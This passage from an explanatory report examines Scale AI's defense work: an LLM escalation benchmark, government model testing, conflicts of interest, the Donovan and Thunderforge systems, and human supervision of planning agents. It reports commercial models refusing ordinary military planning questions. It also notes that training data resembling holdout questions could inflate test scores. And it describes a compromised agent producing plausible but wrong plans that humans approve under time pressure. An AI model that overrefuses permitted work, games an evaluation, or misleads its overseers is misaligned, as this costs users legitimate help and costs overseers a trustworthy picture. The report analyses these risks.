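The researchers found statistically significant differences between models only in escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B chose force more often than the larger Llama 3.1 70B, by 26.36 percent (apparently percentage points). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more aggressive models when it had two options, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a third, it usually chose that.

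The advice also varied by country. When given two options, Qwen2, Gemini and the small Llama model recommended force more than half the time for the United States and Britain. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The situations were not identical for every country, but the results barely changed when the researchers kept only those common to all five.

The study shows that models lean in different directions, and that a ministry could change the advice it gets by changing its supplier. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* later used the study to warn of "dangerous strategic biases" in AI advice. But the test can't show whether a particular lean is dangerous, since a model that never recommends force might be as bad an adviser as one that often does. The researchers stress that the questions have no correct answers, and they did not put them to diplomats or officers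 for comparison.

The models date from 2024. An updated version of the benchmark, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), adds only the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models. The researchers withheld most of the questions to test later models with them, but published their method, sample questions and results. CDAO could do the same with its own tests.

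### The AI Safety Institute agreement

In February 2025, as its one-year CDAO contract was ending, Scale made an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that studies the risks of advanced models. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that Scale was the first outside company authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. Scale and the institute would design tests together, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered.

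Under the terms Scale AI announced, developers could choose whether to share their results with the government, so a company could withhold a score it disliked. This may have encouraged small developers to take part, but it made the scheme a poor way for the government to discover risks.

The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, the center had new agreements with developers that let the government evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

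Scale's position had hardened by then. In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), it complained that developers control what gets tested and what they disclose, a complaint that also applied to the voluntary scheme Scale had joined the year before. It proposed that the government choose the risks and interpret the findings, while outside evaluators write and run the tests. Scale cited its work with CAISI as proof that this can succeed, but did not name a model it had tested there or a decision that the results had changed.

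### Can Scale be an independent tester?

Scale tests LLMs, sells training data to the companies that make them, and sells its own LLM-based software, Donovan, to the military. Meta, which develops the Llama models, has owned 49 percent of Scale since June 2025. It bought the stake after the one-year CDAO contract had ended, so the purchase could not have influenced that work, but it could influence any testing Scale does under its current agreement.

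There is a reasonable case for hiring such a company anyway. Scale does similar work when it prepares training data, writing hard questions and judging the replies, and it has seen how models from many developers fail. It also has staff with security clearances, while most university laboratories have few or none. The government could build its own testing operation, but Scale argues that this would be slow and expensive, and CDAO's complaint about limited techniques suggests that the office did need help.

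Scale has a conflict of interest because it could gain or lose business from the scores. When it announced the CDAO contract, it listed OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among the organizations that trusted it. A bad score could offend a customer worth far more than the contract. It could also lead to a sale, if the developer then bought training data from Scale to fix the weakness. If that data resembled the holdout questions, the model's score would rise by more than its usefulness. This could happen without cheating, simply because the same specialists wrote the training data and the questions.

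Donovan creates a more direct conflict of interest. If CDAO uses Scale's tests to choose between Donovan and a rival product, Scale is evaluating its own product. Scale also has an obvious reason to avoid embarrassing Meta, its largest owner.

The CSIS study offers a little reassurance that Scale can evaluate its customers' models fairly. Scale employees co-wrote the paper, which ranked a Llama model among the most aggressive although Meta was already a customer. But this is limited evidence, because CSIS researchers shared the work, the scoring left little room for favoritism, and Meta had not yet bought its stake in Scale.

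The main safeguard in the CDAO contract was that Defense Department staff helped write the questions and answers. This would protect against a test that favored one developer if the staff also controlled the grading. But the tests were to run on Scale's platform, and the company announced no rule separating its testers from the people who sell training data. In its 2026 proposal, Scale calls for outside evaluators to replace developers' judgment of their own models but does not mention that a developer owns nearly half of Scale.

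CDAO could reduce the conflict by keeping the holdout questions itself and having someone else regrade a sample of the answers. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, goes further and urges the department to lead the testing, with its own staff attacking models to find weaknesses before it buys them. The memo treats Scale's contract as a useful pilot and proposes an extra $10 million to build the department's own capacity.

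Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, pointed out that the Pentagon had cut its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half. The office oversees the testing of major weapons and other military systems under realistic conditions, and it does not report to the people who buy them.

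## Donovan and Thunderforge in military use

Scale sells Donovan and Thunderforge as decision support, which means software that gathers information, drafts plans or compares options before a person decides what to do. By contrast, once a crew has switched on Phalanx, a gun that protects Navy ships, it can find an incoming missile and fire on its own, because nobody could approve the shot in time. Unlike a Phalanx mistake, which does damage immediately, a mistake by Donovan does damage only if someone acts on it, so it matters a great deal whether officers can recognize a wrong answer.

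### How Donovan answers a question

Donovan, which Scale announced in May 2023, lets military staff ask questions about their own documents in ordinary language. Suppose a logistics officer wants to know how many cargo ships a certain port can unload in a day. The answer is in a classified report that no commercial LLM was trained on, so Donovan has to find the report before it can answer.

Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. Software has already split the unit's documents into short passages and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the officer's question the same way and picks out the passages with the closest numbers. In similar systems, the index connects passages by meaning and not just by keyword (Fortune, 2026). A question about unloading ships can therefore turn up a report that mentions only "berth capacity."

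Another program ranks the passages and drops the weaker ones. Donovan sends the question and the remaining passages to an LLM, which writes an answer with links to its sources.

The answer can still be wrong when it links to a real report. Suppose the report reads, "The port can unload four ships a day once engineers repair the north pier." The LLM might link to that sentence and answer that the port can unload four ships a day, leaving out that the pier must be repaired first. An officer who opens the link will catch this mistake. Checking the link won't help if the search misses a newer report that lowers the figure, because the answer will match the outdated report it cites.

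In the 2024 sales presentation that Poulson published, Scale AI listed retrieval and citations among its protections against "overreliance," meaning users trusting an LLM too much. Citations make answers easier to check, but they can also make an unchecked answer look more trustworthy than it is.

Donovan is a platform that can run models from many companies. An early version of Scale AI's product page, *Donovan*, listed OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Meta's Llama 2 for answering questions, translating and drafting reports. The current page focuses on AI agents, which users can build without programming by choosing the data, model and tools and writing the instructions. Scale also supplies ready-made agents, including one that extracts addresses from intelligence text and another that writes mission reports.

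Agents are harder to check than chat because each step builds on the one before. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and nothing catches its errors, it will complete a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time.

### Who has used Donovan

When Scale AI (2023) announced Donovan, it said its work for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was the first deployment of an LLM on a classified network. It also claimed that Donovan could shorten the air tasking cycle, which schedules aircraft for missions, from three days to hours.

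Colonel Joe O'Callaghan then told Scale executives that they had overstated the partnership, according to Jeans and Cai. Their sources said that Scale had no access to the corps's air tasking orders at the time and that nobody had approved Donovan for the "critical use cases" in the press release. Brennan replied that Scale stood by the release.

Months later, Wang pitched Donovan to General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command. Two people familiar with the meeting told Forbes that Kurilla saw a live demonstration and said the product wasn't ready for production. Brennan replied that Kurilla "did not say that to us." Wang said more than 80 government organizations were using Donovan, but Scale did not answer when Forbes asked whether that included those that had signed up for a free trial. Two sources said that trials and pilots made up most of Donovan's use in late 2023, and that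 Scale was struggling to turn them into full contracts.

Wang and these sources could both be right, since an office where three analysts tried the software might count as one of the 80. Scale's 2024 sales presentation listed only nine users, including CDAO, the Joint Staff, NGA, the US commands for Africa, Europe and North America, and an Air Force intelligence center that Scale marked as still in progress. Scale may have listed only some of its customers, but the list did not include the XVIII Airborne Corps, which had been its showcase a year earlier.

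The best independent evidence comes from the Army War College. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes a weeklong secret-level war game in May 2025 in which the college's staff used Donovan. They found three critical deficits that limited its use for essential planning tasks. These included a lack of computational and geospatial capabilities, and procurement difficulties. Software that finds passages about a road can't necessarily work out how long 200 trucks would take to drive it, and planners constantly need that kind of answer. The war game was a single trial, and Scale may have fixed some of these problems since.

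Scale's production agreement with CDAO has made Donovan easier to buy, but the agreement doesn't show how many people use it.

In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its staff an alternative by launching GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal offered Google's Gemini first and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Most of the services adopted it within about two months of the launch, as DefenseScoop reported in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The department's chief technology officer said it had 1.5 million daily users by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

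The portal's versions of these models are approved for sensitive unclassified data, so Donovan has an advantage on classified networks. That advantage may not last, because Donovan already has competition there. The department uses Anthropic's models in its classified work and plans to replace them, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

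Like Donovan, ChatGPT's military version lets people upload files and build custom assistants. In its January 2026 paper *The Agentic Revolution in War*, Scale AI advises the military that it should rarely pay for custom development of something that general-purpose models can do "out of the box." Answering questions about documents now nearly fits that description, which gives Scale a good reason to concentrate on agents.

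### Defense Llama

Commercial LLMs often refuse to discuss warfare. Tadross, Scale's public-sector chief, said this was a problem even on classified networks. An officer who asks for military options in a planning exercise might be told, "You should seek a diplomatic solution." Tadross said such an officer would "slam the laptop closed" (DefenseScoop, *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, 2024).

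In November 2024, Scale announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3, on the same day Meta opened its models to US defense agencies. Scale trained the model further on military doctrine, the laws of war and Defense Department policy, and used human feedback to teach it the style of intelligence reports. Users could access it only through Donovan. Tadross said that some people in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a type of mission, already had access, but he would not name units.

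Scale AI advertised *Defense Llama* as giving "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses." As an example, the product's web page showed a question about choosing a weapon and the model's supposed answer. The Intercept (2024) showed the exchange to munitions and targeting specialists, who found factual errors in the answer and called it useless. They also objected that the question left out nearly everything a specialist would need to know about the target. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said no US targeting team was using an LLM like this to choose weapons.

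A Scale spokesperson replied that the image was a hypothetical example and called it "ridiculous" to treat it as the deployed model's output. Scale later captioned the image "for demo purposes only." The company did not say whether military customers used Defense Llama the way it had advertised.

The example shows a risk in training a model to stop refusing, though it can't establish how accurate the real model is. A good targeting officer given that question would ask for more information or explain why it was the wrong question, while the model in the advertisement simply answered. Users without specialist knowledge have the most reason to ask such a question, and N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, pointed out that they would be less likely to notice the errors.

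### Thunderforge

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Scale to lead a prototype planning system called Thunderforge. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft would supply LLMs, and Anduril, a weapons and software company, would connect Scale's LLM technology to its own modeling and simulation software, Lattice.

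The work is slow by hand because planners need to know the readiness of each unit, the capacity of roads and ports, stocks of ammunition and much else, and many of the computer systems holding this information are old and incompatible. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, staff officers spend hundreds of hours just gathering it. Neither Scale nor the Defense Innovation Unit disclosed what the prototype would cost.

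Suppose a staff at European Command has to move a brigade through the port from the earlier example. Thunderforge would first help gather the facts and draft possible plans, which the military calls courses of action. One plan might send everything through the port, while another might fly in the most urgent equipment. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the government asked in its solicitation for software that could summarize large volumes of information and write draft plans and orders.

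The staff would then test each plan in a simulation. The military has hundreds of simulation models, but most need specialists to set them up and interpret the results, which can take days. With Thunderforge, a planner could type, "What if the port closes for three days?" An agent would turn the question into settings for a simulator, run the simulation and summarize the results. Other agents could change the settings and run it again. One of the first simulators Scale connected was SAFE-SiM, which the Pentagon research agency DARPA developed to model whole campaigns from the seafloor to space.

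Finally, the software would compare the plans by measures such as arrival time, supplies and risk, and the staff would recommend one to the commander. Scale AI wrote that this could cut the time needed to test a plan from weeks or months to hours or days.

This makes thorough testing more practical, particularly in a crisis, when staffs often skip simulations altogether. But an agent could misread the planner's question and close the port on the wrong dates in the simulation. The results also depend on the input data. If planners use an incorrect figure from an LLM, such as that the port can unload four ships a day, even a thousand simulations would produce a precise-looking but wrong estimate of when the brigade will arrive.

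Scale's January 2026 paper is inconsistent about how much of this works. In it, Scale calls agentic systems "mature" and ready for immediate use, but also describes planning agents as a "nascent" capability and says Thunderforge is being tested at the two commands. Scale states clearly that plans that update themselves from live sensor data do not exist yet. European Command's chief of staff called Thunderforge a crucial tool, according to MeriTalk, but that was when the award was announced. The Defense Innovation Unit planned to extend Thunderforge to other commands if it met expectations. In autumn 2026, Scale still mentioned only the original two in its advertising.

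### The 36 percent claim

That advertising also included Scale's most specific claim about results. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the Defense One website, promotes an eBook on cutting "strategic and operational planning time by 36%." In an item about the same eBook, the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes a narrower claim to Breaking Defense. According to that item, a "leading defense research organization" ran an independent test and found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

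Scale's public promotional material does not name the organization or give the number of teams, their experience, the task or the method for judging quality. It is also unclear whether the teams were using Thunderforge.

The headline is also broader than the reported finding. Mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require and what limits it faces, is one of seven steps in the military's joint planning process. If it took a fifth of the total time, completing it in 36 percent less time would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent.

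The number of teams matters because some staffs are much faster than others. If three teams without the software took 20, 30 and 40 hours, and three teams with it took 13, 19 and 26, the average would fall by 36 percent. But by a standard statistical test, there would be about a one-in-five chance of a gap at least that large even if the software made no difference. With 30 teams on each side and the same spread of times, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

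It would also help to know what the control groups used. If they had no AI, the test might show only that an LLM helps with reading and drafting, which planners could get from GenAI.mil. A small test can easily miss a real difference in quality, and graders who knew which teams had the software might have favored them.

The Air Force's DASH experiments, which tested other companies' planning tools, are easier to assess. According to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data, including measures of operators' performance, workload and teamwork. The software was faster, but some of its plans were wrong. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that subtle errors were harder to catch and took more expertise to correct. A comparison of speed should therefore include the time people spend finding and fixing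 these errors.

In its January paper, Scale had urged the military to test planning staffs that use agents against staffs that don't, which would be a good way to settle the matter. The 36 percent figure may come from such a test, and publishing the design and results would let commanders judge whether to expect the same gain.

### How closely people should supervise agents

Scale's January paper argues that commanders should move from being "in the loop", where software needs their approval before it can go ahead, to being "on the loop", where it goes ahead on its own while they supervise and can step in.

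The argument rests on speed. No person can assess each of a thousand attacking drones, and systems such as Phalanx already fire faster than people can approve each shot. In *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) extend the point to command in general, calling the review of every piece of data "a fatal bottleneck." They want commanders to set aims and limits and concentrate on strategy while agents work through the details.

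This is convincing for missile defense but much less so for Thunderforge. Scale complains that a major plan can take two years to write. If agents cut that to two weeks, a staff could spend several days checking the result and still finish far sooner. A crisis leaves less time, but usually enough for someone to read a plan before approving it.

Scale also uses "on the loop" for a commander who chooses among plans that AI agents have prepared. The commander still makes the final decision, but people may have checked few of the steps behind it. A commander who sees three plans can't consider a fourth that an agent discarded, and may not realize that all three depend on the same mistake about a port.

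Suppose agents produce 1,000 pieces of analysis during a shift, and an officer needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 50 hours, so Scale is right that there is a bottleneck. Checking a random 50 would take only two and a half hours. But if 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, the officer will find one on average and has about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

People also check less carefully when software is usually right, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. Scale's eBook covers this bias, and its January paper warns that an agent under an enemy's control might produce "plausible-but-wrong courses of action humans approve under tempo." The paper adds that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive and still hide an error. On its Donovan page, however, Scale promotes "transparent detailed reasoning" as a way for users to understand how an agent reached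 its answer.

In the paper, Scale supports more autonomy for agents where time is short, the task is narrow or the effects are reversible. It expects people to keep making decisions about individual targets, fighting in cities and actions that could escalate a war. This division is sensible but leaves many cases in between. Some think-tank work on the subject comes from people close to the company. A Scale director co-wrote *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* with Jensen, and CDAO funded it.

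An example in Scale's own paper is a better guide to when supervision can be relaxed. In 2020, JAIC tested software that monitored security cameras for intruders. It matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did badly at dawn and dusk. JAIC therefore advised bases that they could halve the number of guards when the software worked well, but should use all of them, and perhaps switch the software off, at dawn and dusk or in bad weather. Scale has not published similar results for Thunderforge, from which a commander could learn what kinds of plans its agents get wrong and when to check them most closely.
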